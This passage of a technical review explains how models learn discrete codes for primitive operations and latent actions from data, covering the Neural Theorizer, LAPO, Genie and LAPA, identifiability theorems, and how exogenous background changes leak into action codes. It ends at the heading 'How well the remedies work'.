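The test succeeds if ŷ₂ matches y₂. A second test runs the program on x₁ to measure how well the model explains the pair from which it inferred the program. Success on the second test alone is weak evidence. Four choices from six codes give 1,296 sequences, enough to assign a different one to each of the grid's 100 cells, so a program could specify where the object should end up and ignore how it moved. Such a program would explain its own pair perfectly but send the next object to the same cell.

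### Results on the grid

Baek and colleagues compared the Neural Theorizer with models that explain each pair with a single code. The discrete baseline chooses one symbol from a codebook of 36, following video systems such as Genie and LAPO (*Learning to Act without Actions*, 2023). The continuous baseline uses one vector of real numbers. The table gives the share of exact matches on the hardest split, averaged over three training runs.

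| System | Explains its own pair, familiar programs | Transfer, familiar programs | Transfer, new combinations | Transfer, longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete baseline | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Continuous baseline | 0.975 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Neural Theorizer | 0.914 | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.845 |
| Neural Theorizer with search | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.907 |

The discrete baseline beats the basic Neural Theorizer on familiar programs. The baseline's symbols stand for whole displacements, which transfer well between starting positions. But it has no symbol for a new displacement and can't explain even the original pair.

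The continuous baseline fails differently. It reconstructs 97.5% of familiar pairs, but its explanations almost never work on another object. Baek and colleagues conclude that its vector stores details of the particular result. Adjusting the vector at test time raised reconstruction of the familiar pairs to 99.4%, but transfer to other objects stayed at zero.

The Neural Theorizer transferred to 93.3% of new combinations, which include "down", "left" and "right" on their own. Its nearly one-to-one code–primitive table for this split and its primitiveness of 1.000 are strong evidence that it recovered the four moves. Transfer alone would be weaker evidence, because the six-code alternative can also express all the held-out displacements. That codebook would produce "down" as "down-two, up" and fail mainly when an object started one row above the bottom edge.

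### Arithmetic and image editing

The multiplication tests distinguish the quality of the codes from the model's ability to choose among them. In the hardest arithmetic split, multiplication by 3 and multiplication by 5 never appear alone in training. One of the longer test programs turns 73 into 273,750, which requires multiplying by 5 four times, by 3 once and by 2 once, with every digit correct throughout.

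| Transfer in the hardest arithmetic split | Discrete baseline | Neural Theorizer | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar programs | 0.668 | 0.792 | 0.809 |
| New combinations | 0.004 | 0.345 | 0.759 |
| Longer programs | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.524 |

In the version with search, the programmer samples 1,024 candidate programs for the first pair instead of taking its first choice. The system keeps the candidates that reproduce y₁ exactly and selects the one sampled most often. It never uses the answer to the second pair. When training included about two thirds of the short programs, search raised transfer from 0.573 to 0.959 on new combinations and from 0.019 to 0.696 on longer programs.

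Search improves the results without changing the codebook or the executor, so the basic system must have had usable operations that it failed to combine. The code–primitive tables are consistent with this. The codebook had room for 16 codes, but Baek and colleagues report that the model used only the ones for the four true multipliers. Processing a batch with 1,024 samples took almost 180 times as long as without search.

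The image results are less clear. Requiring every pixel to match would be too strict, so Baek and colleagues measured the average difference between the predicted and correct images. In the hardest split, the Neural Theorizer's transfer error on new combinations was 0.12, compared with 0.16 or 0.17 for the baselines and 0.212 for leaving the image unchanged. The system learned something reusable, but an average error doesn't show whether it applied the right edits imprecisely or applied somewhat different edits.

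The code–primitive table for images can't settle this because it has no category for composite or unrecognisable codes. Baek and colleagues assign each code to whichever option gives the lowest reconstruction loss, either one of the true edits or "no change". A code that rotated the picture and also brightened it a little would count as a rotation. They report that, with about two thirds of the programs in training, the model recovered all three edits that never appeared alone. The table shows that the nearest edits were the right ones, which is weaker evidence than the exact matches in the other two worlds.

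### What did the work besides reconstruction

Baek and colleagues changed several parts of the system and retested it on the hardest grid split. The last two rows of the table use 36 codes.

| Version | Primitiveness | Transfer, familiar programs | Transfer, new combinations | Transfer, longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 6 codes | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.845 |
| No state grounding | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
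| 36 codes | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.976 | 0.930 |
| λ = 1.2 | 0.213 | 0.621 | 0.160 | 0.169 |
| λ = 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.856 | 0.956 | 0.748 |

The model did not need a small codebook. With 36 codes, it had room for a separate symbol for each of the 24 short displacements, but it still found the four moves and transferred better than before. This version is also fairer to compare with the discrete baseline, which had the same number of codes and never transferred to new combinations. The main remaining differences are that the model uses one executor repeatedly and grounds the executor's intermediate states.

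Removing grounding destroyed the match with the primitives, but it also stopped the model from explaining any familiar pairs. The experiment therefore shows that this system needs grounding to train at all, not that grounding leads a model to the true primitives when several codebooks reconstruct equally well.

The results for λ address that choice more directly. At λ = 1.2, primitiveness fell to 0.213, slightly below the 0.25 a model would score by memorising only "up", and many codes stood for composite moves. The model could still explain 73.2% of its own familiar pairs. At λ = 0.8, primitiveness was perfect, but transfer to longer programs was worse than in the standard version. Even at λ = 1, where most codes matched the four moves, a few captured composites such as right-down. These extra codes don't lower primitiveness, which measures only whether each primitive has a code in the codebook.

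The model's success therefore depended on the step-by-step executor, the grounding loss and a length rule weak enough to let the model split a change into parts. The experimenters also designed the training programs to contain enough clues about every primitive. None of these makes the true codebook the only possible solution, so success also depends on which solution training happens to find.

### Two codes that swap meanings

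Primitiveness has a more serious blind spot than extra codes. Suppose that "up" and "down" have normal codes, but the codes for horizontal movement depend on where the object is:

| Code | Object in the left half of the grid | Object in the right half of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| A | Moves left | Moves right |
| B | Moves right | Moves left |

For any object and either direction, one of the two codes gives the correct result, even though neither code means "left" or "right". The formula for primitiveness takes the best code separately for each input, so this codebook scores a perfect 1.0.

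In the code–primitive table, about half of A's counts fall under "left" and half under "right", and the same is true of B. The purity of each code, the share of its uses that fall under its most common true label, is therefore about 50%. Baek and colleagues mention a similar measure, "action purity", as a complement to primitiveness, but give no values for it.

The transfer test also exposes this problem. If the first object moves left in the left half of the grid, the model infers code A, but applying code A to an object in the right half moves it right. Transfer of single horizontal moves therefore fails whenever the two objects start in different halves, which is about half the time.

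The training losses don't rule this codebook out. The programmer receives the current state at every step, so it can always select the code that works there. Reconstruction is perfect, every state is valid and the programs are no longer than usual. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) gives a formal account of codes whose meaning depends on context.

The grid results show that the Neural Theorizer avoided this failure. On familiar programs in the hardest split, it explained 91.4% of its own pairs and transferred to 91.1% of new inputs. If its codes had often changed meaning with position, the transfer rate would have been much lower.

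A milder form appeared when the pictures became more complicated. In *BabyTheorist*, Baek, Baek and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 15 by 15 grids of coloured shapes, with operations that included rotations, reflections and colour changes. In some selected examples, the model rotated the shapes correctly, then ran a code that should have moved them by 4, 5 and 5 cells but moved them by 3, 3 and 4. When the experimenters decoded the rotated picture, encoded it again and ran the same code, the movements were correct.

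The code's effect therefore depended on details of the internal state that remained after grounding but were lost when the picture was encoded again. Encoding the picture again doesn't always help, because it broke three other examples that had been correct. Baek and colleagues chose these cases by hand, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

The follow-up also shows how much the first results depended on simple worlds. *BabyTheorist* has eight levels of increasing difficulty, and a model must solve 80% of a level's tasks to advance. With one object in each picture, the Neural Theorizer got as far as the second level. With several objects, it failed the first, solving about 37% of tasks with two objects and 23% with three. In single-step tasks where only one of two objects should change, it made the right change to the wrong object 25% of the time. In one example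 from Baek and colleagues, the model changed the rightmost object, a choice that fitted both pairs it had seen but not the hidden rule.

A separate program given the true operations and a perfect executor passed all eight levels of the simplest version, which suggests that much of the difficulty there lies in discovering the operations. But it failed the first level of the three-object version, where choosing and combining known operations is already hard.

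### Primitives chosen by the experimenter

Even a perfect match would be a match with only one possible list of primitives. In the image world, rotating a picture twice and flipping it horizontally has the same effect as flipping it vertically. A codebook without a vertical flip could therefore express every edit, but it would score lower for lacking one of the eight official primitives. The images don't require a separate code for the vertical flip, though people might well prefer to have a name for it.

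*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) found a similar gap in a different system, which searches for reusable operators that compress descriptions of events. The study compared these operators with Schank's handwritten list of basic event types. On synthetic events, the discovered operators compressed the data almost as well as Schank's. On ATOMIC, a collection of everyday events, they covered all cases, while Schank's list covered only 10%. The discovered operators overlapped with Schank's list but also included many new ones, many of which described changes in what people want or feel.

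This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in the Neural Theorizer's worlds, because operations such as "left" and "multiply by 3" already have everyday names. Baek and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept. They say it is limited to small sets of discrete primitives, short programs and deterministic changes, and that its codes are not guaranteed to match human concepts or true causal factors.

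## Action codes from video: when they match the real controls

The discrete baseline that failed on new combinations in the grid world comes from research on video, where the hidden operation is the action the player or robot on screen has just taken. Videos of people playing games or handling objects are plentiful, but they rarely record the buttons pressed or the commands sent to a motor. Latent action learning tries to fill this gap by giving each pair of successive frames a code, called a latent action, that is meant to represent the action between them.

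In a game or simulator, experimenters can log the real controls, such as "left" and "jump", hide them from the model, and compare them with the learned codes afterwards. These controls serve as the ground-truth primitives.

### How LAPO infers an action

Schmidt and Jiang introduced Latent Action Policies, or LAPO, in *Learning to Act without Actions*. It trains two networks together:

1. The inverse model receives the frames before and after an action and outputs a vector. A codebook lookup turns this vector into a discrete code.
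2. The forward model receives the earlier frames and the code, and predicts the later frame.
3. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one.

The pair works as an autoencoder for changes between frames. The forward model already has the earlier frames, so the code needs to supply only what is new. In a deterministic game, the player's action describes this very compactly, so Schmidt and Jiang expected that a tight limit on the code would push it towards the true action.

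The trained inverse model then labels the whole video collection with codes, and another network learns to predict from each frame the code for the player's action. To play the game, the system still has to translate codes into button presses, which it can learn to do from a few labelled examples.

### What LAPO's codes looked like in 2023

Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. The videos, about eight million frames in all, came from expert AI players, so the true actions were available. For each game, they plotted the latent actions in two dimensions and coloured each point by the true action.

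In seven games, including Maze and Miner, the points formed clear clusters that matched the actions. In five others, including CoinRun and Jumper, the clusters were more fragmented. Those games mostly show only the part of the level around the character, so moving reveals new scenery that the forward model can't predict from earlier frames. Schmidt and Jiang suggest that the codes had to record this scenery as well as the action. In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026), Xie, Feng and colleagues found that LAPO's codes can also record background motion.

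Even some of the clear maps had several clusters for the same action. In BigFish, every action had four, probably because the same action has different effects in different parts of the game. The maps are also fairly weak evidence about the discrete codes, because they show the vectors before the codebook lookup and don't measure how well the clusters match the actions.

A more practical test was translating the codes into button presses. With fewer than 256 labelled examples, LAPO matched an agent that had learned from scratch over four million steps of play. More labels helped, but performance levelled off below that of a version that also practised in the game. Schmidt and Jiang think this is because one code could stand for different actions in different states, and the translator received only the code.

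A version trained without the codebook predicted the next frame with much lower reconstruction loss, but its codes were less useful and the resulting agents played worse.

### Scaling up: Genie and LAPA

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (*Genie*, 2024) trained Genie, a Google DeepMind system with 11 billion parameters, on 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games. The system has only eight action codes. A user supplies a starting picture and picks a code, and the model generates the next frame. They report that each code kept its meaning across different pictures, so users could learn the codes like the buttons on a new controller.

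"Genie: Generative Interactive Environments" tested its action codes in CoinRun, a game the model was almost certainly not trained on. Genie's inverse model labelled expert videos with codes, and a policy learned to predict those codes. With 200 labelled examples to translate codes into buttons, the policy solved as many levels as one trained on the true actions. The translation ignored the current frame, so the policy should have done worse if the codes often changed meaning. However, the test counted solved levels, and a player can press some wrong buttons and still finish a level.

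Genie's "controllability" score is weaker evidence of what the codes mean. It measures how much further a generated video departs from the original when the codes are random instead of inferred from the original. A high score shows that the codes affect the picture, but a model in which the same code meant "left" in one game and "right" in another could score just as well.

In *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (2024), Ye, Jang and colleagues used latent actions to train robots. Their system, LAPA, first learns codes for the changes between frames. A vision-language model with seven billion parameters then learns to predict these codes from a picture and a written instruction, and finally trains on a small set of real robot commands.

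In a simulation of an arm pushing blocks around a table, LAPA's codes clustered by the direction of the arm's movement. Codes learned from many robots also had similar effects on different arms. The code 1-1-3-2, for example, moved them down and to the left. Ye and colleagues describe this analysis as qualitative. In videos of people, some codes also captured camera movement.

LAPA completed 62% of familiar tasks in the block-pushing simulation, compared with 15.6% without pretraining and 77% for a model pretrained on the true actions. The gain over no pretraining shows that the codes were useful, but not that each one matched a single command. The final stage of training could correct many mismatches, because it replaces the layer that predicted the codes and adjusts the whole language model.

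The three systems set very different limits on the code:

| System | Code for each change | Possible codes |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 8 symbols, each from a set of 64 | About 280 trillion |
| Genie | 1 symbol from a set of 8 | 8 |
| LAPA | 4 symbols, each from a set of 8 | 4,096 |

LAPO had enough codes to give every frame in its training data a different one, while Genie had too few to give each button in a large set its own code.

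Recorded controls are also an imperfect ground truth. *CLAW* (2026) points out that the log in Crafter, a survival game, records the player's commands, not their effects. Different commands can produce almost the same change, and the picture can change when the player does nothing. Delays cause a similar problem for LAPO, which assigns an action to when its effect becomes visible. Learned codes may therefore fail to match the log because the video lacks the necessary information.

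### Three requirements for an action code

Lachapelle worked out conditions under which learning from video must recover the actions. In this analysis, x is the current frame, a is one of k possible actions and x′ is the next frame. The world is deterministic, so x′ = g(x, a) for some fixed function g. The encoder, which is LAPO's inverse model, should meet three requirements:

- **Determinism:** the same action in the same state always receives the same code, which we can write as v(x, a).
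- **Disentanglement:** the code depends only on the action, so v(x, a) = v(a) and each action has the same code in every state.
- **Informativeness:** different actions receive different codes.

Codes that meet these requirements recover the real controls up to renaming. A few labels can then be enough, because a translator only has to learn which button each code stands for. If a code's meaning depends on the state, the translator also needs the state and will usually need more examples.

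To encourage determinism, Lachapelle adds a penalty to the reconstruction loss:

average of ‖x′ − ĝ(x, â)‖² + β H(q)

Here â is the learned code and ĝ is the forward model. The encoder gives each code a probability, q(â | x, x′), and H(q) is the entropy of those probabilities. The entropy is zero if the encoder is certain of one code and positive otherwise. The constant β > 0 sets the size of the penalty. Both networks must be continuous, meaning their outputs can't jump as the frames change gradually. The model needs at least k codes.

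Lachapelle then makes four assumptions about the data:

| Assumption | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous dynamics | For each action, a small change in x causes only a small change in x′ | Determinism, together with distinct effects |
| Distinct effects | In any state, different actions lead to different next frames | Determinism, together with continuous dynamics |
| Connected states | The states in which the demonstrator takes a given action form one connected region | Disentanglement |
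| Overlap | For any two actions, there is a state in which the demonstrator might take either | Informativeness |

The first step of the proof is that the loss can be zero when the dynamics are continuous and the actions have distinct effects, because the encoder can identify the true action and the forward model can reproduce g. Every optimal solution must therefore have zero reconstruction error and zero entropy.

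Zero entropy means each code has a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which gives determinism. For a given action, these probabilities vary continuously with the state, so they can't switch between 0 and 1 within a connected region. The action must keep the same code throughout the region, which gives disentanglement. Two actions also can't share a code. If they did, then in a state where both can occur, the forward model would make one prediction for two different next frames and be wrong for at least one, so the loss could not be zero.

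### Left and right on a rail

Lachapelle illustrates entanglement with an example in which code 1 means "left" in state x₀ and "right" in state x₁, while code 2 means the reverse. A similar swap occurs on the Neural Theorizer's grid.

We can see why a connected region prevents this by imagining a robot gripper that moves 0.1 metres left or right along a rail. Position x₀ is 0.2, position x₁ is 0.8, and the videos show both moves from every position between them. The forward model predicts the gripper's next position.

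The encoder gives a left move code 1 with probability 1 at 0.2 and probability 0 at 0.8. Somewhere in between, the probability must be one half, where the entropy is about 0.69 and the model incurs a penalty. The forward model has a similar problem. It has to read code 1 as "0.1 left" at 0.2 and "0.1 right" at 0.8, so somewhere in between it must predict no movement, which gives a squared error of 0.01 for either real move.

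However, the penalty for swapping the codes can be very small. The networks could make the swap within a short stretch of rail and be correct everywhere else. If 1% of the recorded moves start in that stretch and β is 1, the average loss can be about 0.007 or less, and a shorter stretch would reduce it further. The theorem covers only solutions with the lowest possible loss, which real training rarely reaches, so a nearly perfect score doesn't rule out swapped codes.

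### Two rooms with no path between them

When the states aren't connected, swapping the codes can cost nothing at all. Suppose that the videos show a robot in a blue room and the same robot in a green room. It moves left and right in both, but no video shows it going from one room to the other. The model could learn these codes:

| Code | Blue room | Green room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Right |
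| 2 | Right | Left |

The encoder and forward model can both distinguish the rooms by wall colour. Neither receives a frame from between the rooms, so they can match codes to actions differently in each room without a discontinuity. Every prediction is correct, the encoder always gives one code a probability of 1, and the loss is exactly zero. As on the grid, a transfer test from one room to the other would show that the codes had swapped meanings.

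The number of wrong solutions grows quickly with the number of rooms. There are 24 ways to assign four codes to four actions. With ten separate rooms, only one in 24⁹ combinations, or about one in 2.6 trillion, uses the same assignment in every room.

*Olaf-World* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for continuous codes. The prediction loss stays the same if the encoder applies a different reversible transformation to its codes in each context and the decoder reverses it. The loss never compares codes from different videos, so minimizing it doesn't require the codes to be consistent across videos.

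The Neural Theorizer's grid is an extreme case of disconnected states because its objects always occupy whole cells, with no pictures between one position and the next. Continuity therefore can't prevent the codes from swapping meanings in the right half of the grid. Genie's training videos come from hundreds of games, with no gradual path from one to another, so Lachapelle's theorem can't explain why its codes kept their meanings across games. A more likely explanation is that reusing one rule is easier for a network than learning a separate one for each game.

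Jiang and colleagues measured how well action codes carry over between camera views. They trained probes, which are small supervised models, to predict eight movement and camera controls from the frozen codes. The table gives the probes' F1 scores, which account for both missed actions and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

| Model and probe's training view | First-person test | Third-person test |
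|---|---|---|
| AdaWorld, first-person | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| AdaWorld, third-person | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Olaf-World, first-person | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Olaf-World, third-person | 0.59 | 0.83 |

AdaWorld, an earlier system, learns from prediction loss with a standard penalty on its codes. Olaf-World also ties the codes to changes in the features of a separate, pretrained video model, which gives different videos a common reference. This made the actions easier to read from the codes in both views. But a probe trained on one view still scored about 0.2 lower on the other view than a probe trained on that other view, so the codes still depended partly on the camera. Jiang and colleagues expected some of this gap, because turning the camera changes the picture differently in the two views.

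### Two degenerate solutions

Reconstruction can also succeed with codes that are useless for identifying the action. In Lachapelle's first example, the code has unlimited capacity, so the encoder copies the whole next frame into the code and the forward model copies the frame back out. The loss is zero, but the code describes the result instead of the action. It also violates disentanglement, because moving left from two different places gives two different codes.

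Discrete codes can help partly because a finite set of codes can't copy every possible frame exactly. In Lachapelle's theorem, the set can be much larger than the number of actions, as long as the other conditions hold. LAPO didn't meet all those conditions, and its duplicate clusters in BigFish are the kind of result the theorem would rule out.

The other degenerate solution appears when the demonstrator is completely predictable. If the robot always moves left in the blue room and right in the green room, the forward model can predict the next frame from the wall colour without using the code. The encoder can then give both moves code 1 and still achieve zero loss.

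This example satisfies the assumption of connected states, because each action occurs in only one room. Code 1 also labels each action consistently. But the overlap assumption fails because there is no state in which the robot might take either action, so left and right can share a code. More videos of the same behaviour would not help, because the demonstrator has to make different choices in similar situations.

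### Why a VQ-VAE might escape the guarantee

The theorem relies on an encoder whose probabilities change gradually, whereas a VQ-VAE's lookup jumps from one code to another. Lachapelle conjectures that a VQ-VAE can therefore assign several codes to one action even in a connected region, but leaves the question for future work.

The gripper shows how this could happen if the model has two spare codes:

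| Gripper's position | Code for left | Code for right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| Above 0.6 | 2 | 1 |

Code 1 means "left" at one end of the rail and "right" at the other. It never occurs in the middle, so the forward model can change its prediction for code 1 gradually there without error. The same is true of code 2. The reconstruction loss is zero even though the states are connected and both moves occur everywhere.

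With only two codes, the forward model would have no unused stretch in which to make the change. A small codebook therefore gives some protection, but a designer who doesn't know the number of actions can't easily choose the right size. The commitment loss in ordinary VQ-VAE training might also help, because it penalizes the encoder's output for moving away from one codebook vector to reach another. This penalty could be small if the vectors were close together.

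### Choice and chance

Lachapelle's theorem also requires a deterministic world, so that any difference between two outcomes from the same state must come from the action. If chance also affects outcomes, the codes may describe outcomes instead of actions. In an example from *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026), the first action can lead to either of two states, so its transitions receive two codes. The second action leads to one of the same states and shares its code. In the example's data, the first action leads to the shared state three times and the second does so five times. Translating the shared code back into an action therefore selects the first action three times in eight, and that action may then lead to the other state.

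*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) shows that video from a single demonstrator generally isn't enough to tell the demonstrator's choices from random changes. For example, if a television in a video keeps changing channel, someone may be using a remote control, or the television may be broken.

Suppose that the next frame shows channel 1 half the time and channel 2 half the time. Perhaps the viewer chooses between the channels by tossing a coin and the television always obeys. Or perhaps the viewer chooses in the same way but the television obeys only three times in four. Both explanations predict channel 1 with probability one half:

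- ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½
- ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½

The actions have different effects in the two explanations, so renaming them can't remove the difference. No amount of video from this viewer would be enough to determine which explanation is correct.

### What several demonstrators add

Videos from several viewers can help show what changes the channel, if we know who was watching in each one. If the channel changes equally often for everyone, the television is probably changing it by itself. If it changes more often for some people, their choices must be responsible, provided the viewers don't differ in any other way that affects the television.

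In Schur's model, each demonstrator e has their own policy, πₑ(a | o), which gives the probability of action a after observation o. The effects of the actions are the same for everyone. The probability of the next observation o′ is therefore

p(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ p(o′ | o, a) πₑ(a | o)

For a fixed o, we can collect these probabilities into matrices and write P = TΠ. Each column of P contains the outcome probabilities for one demonstrator, which we can estimate from the videos. Each column of T contains the outcome probabilities for one action, and each column of Π contains the probabilities that one demonstrator chooses each action. The task is to recover T and Π from P.

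Suppose that the channel changes 90% of the time for viewer A, 20% for viewer B and 55% for viewer C. If the only actions are pressing a button and leaving it alone, at least two explanations fit perfectly:

| | Faulty television | Obedient television |
|---|---|---|
| Channel changes after a press | 90% | 100% |
| Channel changes without a press | 20% | 0% |
| How often A, B and C press | 100%, 0%, 50% | 90%, 20%, 55% |
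| det(TᵀT) | 0.49 | 1 |

For viewer C, the faulty-television explanation gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%, as required. Schur chooses between the explanations by minimising det(TᵀT), which measures how far apart the actions' effects are. This favours the faulty-television explanation, which makes the actions only as different as needed to fit the data.

The rule isn't always right, because the same data could have come from a television that responds to every press and viewers who press 90%, 20% and 55% of the time. To rule this out, Schur requires the demonstrators' policies to be "sufficiently scattered", or varied enough to reveal each action's separate effect. The actions' effects must also be linearly independent, so that no action has the same effect as a mixture of the others. Under these conditions, and if the number of actions is known, minimising det(TᵀT) recovers the actions'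 effects and the demonstrators' policies, up to renaming the actions.

The diversity condition is demanding. With two actions, it requires one demonstrator who always presses the button and another who never does. With three actions, no demonstrator has to choose the same action every time. Six demonstrators would be enough if each split their choices 3 to 1 between two actions and each of the six possible splits were represented. But each demonstrator would still have to avoid one action entirely, and the guarantee covers every state only if the demonstrators are diverse enough in each state.

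The matrices identify the actions separately in each state, so an action's name could still change from one state to another. As in Lachapelle's theorem, continuity and connected states prevent this. If the actions' effects change gradually and no two actions ever have the same effect, each action must keep the same name throughout a connected region. A few labelled examples can then match the names to the real controls. If the videos come from two separate rooms, each room needs its own labels.

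The demonstrators must also influence the next frame only through their actions. Home videos could easily violate this condition, because each viewer may own a different television. If viewer A's television has more faults than the others, the method could mistake those faults for A's choices.

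## Action codes that record the background instead of the action

Faulty televisions, moving curtains, passing shadows and shaking cameras all cause exogenous changes, which are changes between frames that the agent's action did not cause. A latent action model has to predict the whole next frame, so its code can reduce the loss by describing these changes as well as the action. If the code is short and the background changes the frame more than the action does, the trained code can leave the action out.

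### Why reconstruction keeps the largest changes

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, demonstrated this with a model simple enough to solve exactly. A frame is a list of numbers, x, and the next frame is

x′ = x + q + ε

where q is the change caused by the action and ε is the exogenous change. The inverse model and the forward model are both linear:

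- z = Cx + Dx′
- x̂′ = Ax + Bz

Here z is the code, x̂′ is the predicted frame, and A, B, C and D are matrices that training adjusts. The code contains k numbers, far fewer than the frame. Combining the three equations gives the prediction error:

x′ − x̂′ = (I − A − BC − BD)x + (I − BD)(q + ε)

where I is the identity matrix. If the changes are uncorrelated with the current frame, the best choice of A makes the first term zero, whatever the other matrices are. The remaining loss is the average of ‖(I − BD)(q + ε)‖².

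The product BD passes the change through k numbers, so it can preserve at most k directions of change. The loss is smallest when these are the k directions in which q + ε varies most. This is principal component analysis, which linear autoencoders also perform. The remaining loss is the sum of the variances in the discarded directions. Since the loss depends only on the sum of q and ε, minimising it can favour the action only through the size of the change the action causes.

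Suppose a fixed camera films a robot gripper in front of a curtain, and the code is a single number. The gripper's movements change the picture with a variance of 1. The curtain moves independently and changes different pixels, with a variance of 4.

| What the code records | What the prediction misses | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Curtain | Gripper | 1 |
| Gripper | Curtain | 4 |

A code that mixes the gripper and the curtain has a loss between 1 and 4, so training discards the gripper. A code with two numbers could reduce the loss to zero, but it would also record the curtain. Those numbers could also be different mixtures of gripper and curtain, which would reconstruct the frame equally well.

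Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with eight-dimensional actions and eight-dimensional background changes. When the background had a quarter of the action's variance, the code recorded the action first, and a code of eight numbers worked best. When the background had four times the action's variance, as in the example, the code recorded the background first, so no code length captured the action while excluding the background. Random sensor noise did little harm, because it adds the same variance in every direction and doesn't change which directions vary most.

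In the same analysis, the linear model captures all the information about the action without any labels, provided there is no exogenous change and the code is long enough.

Zhang and colleagues analysed only continuous codes and left codebooks for future work, but a small example shows that discrete codes can have the same problem. Suppose the gripper's change is always +1 or −1, the curtain's is always +2 or −2, and the model has two codes. The loss is 1 if the codes distinguish the curtain's movements and 4 if they distinguish the gripper's. With four codes the loss can be zero, but each gripper movement then has two codes, one for each movement of the curtain.

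Predictable demonstrators make the problem worse because the code can leave out whatever the current frame already reveals, as in the example of the blue and green rooms. In the simulations, the more predictable the demonstrator was, the less the code revealed about the action. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest adding more exploratory behaviour to the training videos.

### Why the next background enters the code

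Some information about even a weak background can enter the code, although the linear model records the largest changes first. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* for linear models in which the background can vary in every direction of the observation space. In such a model, every code that achieves the lowest possible loss is statistically dependent on the background in the next frame.

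Action codes can record the background because the forward model receives the current background but not the next one. If the code contained no information about the next background, the forward model would always make the same prediction for a given action and current frame, although the real next frame would vary. An encoder that encoded some of this variation from the next frame could reduce the error without any change to the forward model, so the original code could not have had the lowest loss.

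The proposition doesn't establish how much background enters the code, and the amount could be tiny if the background hardly changes. When Lee and colleagues made the background switch more often in linear simulations, more of the code's variation came from the background, and the action became harder to predict from the code.

### Swapping the next frame

Lee and colleagues also tested LAPA, the robot system whose discrete codes have four symbols. They used recordings of a real robot and altered versions that show the same movements performed by a simulated robot with a different body. The robot's body counts as exogenous here because the action is the same in both versions. The test works as follows:

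1. The inverse model receives the original current frame and the altered next frame, and produces a code.
2. The forward model receives the original current frame and this code, and predicts the next frame.
3. The experimenters compare the prediction with the original next frame and with the altered one.

The prediction looked like the altered frame. If the code had described only the movement, the prediction would have shown the original robot in its new position.

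Lee and colleagues measured similarity in decibels, where a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error. The prediction scored 7.3 dB lower against the true next frame than LAPA's normal reconstruction did, or about five times the squared error. Against the altered frame, it scored only 1.9 dB lower than LAPA's normal reconstruction of the altered pair. The altered pictures were not much harder to reconstruct in general, since their normal reconstruction was 1.4 dB worse than that of the originals.

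Four symbols are too few to store a picture, but presumably enough to indicate what kind of robot to draw. The test shows that a small discrete code can carry information about appearance and that the forward model uses it. It doesn't show how much of LAPA's code describes the background in ordinary videos, where a robot's body never changes between frames.

### A shorter code is not enough

Designers often limit the size of the code to stop it from copying the next frame. But this doesn't help if the background changes more than the action, because a shorter code loses the action first.

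A very small code can also fail to describe complicated actions. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on varied internet videos, in which people dance, cars enter the picture and leaves move on trees. Models with a codebook predicted the next frame only slightly better than a model with no code. In one example, continuous codes captured a man walking into the scene, while discrete codes captured only some of the motion. But continuous codes with more capacity can also record more background motion, such as the moving leaves.

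### Four remedies in the curtain example

Researchers have proposed several other ways to keep the background out of the code. The table shows how four of them would change the losses in the gripper and curtain example, where the code is a single number.

| Training method | Loss if the code records the gripper | Loss if the code records the curtain |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction alone | 4 | 1 |
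| Data augmentation | 4 | 1 |
| Features that shrink the curtain's changes to a third | 0.44 | 1 |
| Reconstruction across two backgrounds | 4 | 5 |
| Action labels, with a weight of 5 | 4 | 6 |

**Data augmentation** alters the training frames in ways that shouldn't affect the action. For example, a robot-learning system called IGOR applies one crop to both of the inverse model's frames and a different crop to the forward model's frames. Zhang and colleagues proved that a linear version of this method removes the current picture from the code, so "no change" has the same code in every scene. But the method then performs principal component analysis on the same sum of action and background. Augmentation adds the designer's knowledge that cropping doesn't matter, but no information about whether the gripper or the curtain matters.

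**Noise-robust features** replace the pixels with the output of a pretrained vision model. Lee and colleagues show that the average size of the exogenous change depends on how often the background changes and how strongly the features respond when it does. Designers can't control how often a curtain moves, but they can choose features that respond less to its movement. If the features shrink the curtain's changes to a third of their original size, its variance falls from 4 to 4/9, and the best code records the gripper. The extra information comes from the vision model's training. The features help only if they respond weakly to the background and still respond to the action.

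**Reconstruction across backgrounds** needs two versions of the same movement with different backgrounds. The model infers a code from one version and uses it to predict the next frame of the other. A code for the first curtain doesn't help predict the second, so it leaves both the gripper and the curtain unexplained, for a loss of 5. A code for the gripper leaves only the curtain unexplained. The pairing adds the information that both versions contain the same action. But if the two versions are camera views of the same room, a person walking past appears in both, and the code may still record that person.

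**Action labels** add a second loss, the error in predicting the recorded action from the code. A code for the curtain gives no information about the action, so this error is 1, and a weight of 5 raises the total loss from 1 to 6. In this example, any weight above 3 makes the gripper the better choice. Labels identify which changes go with the action, information that reconstruction lacks.

### How well the remedies work

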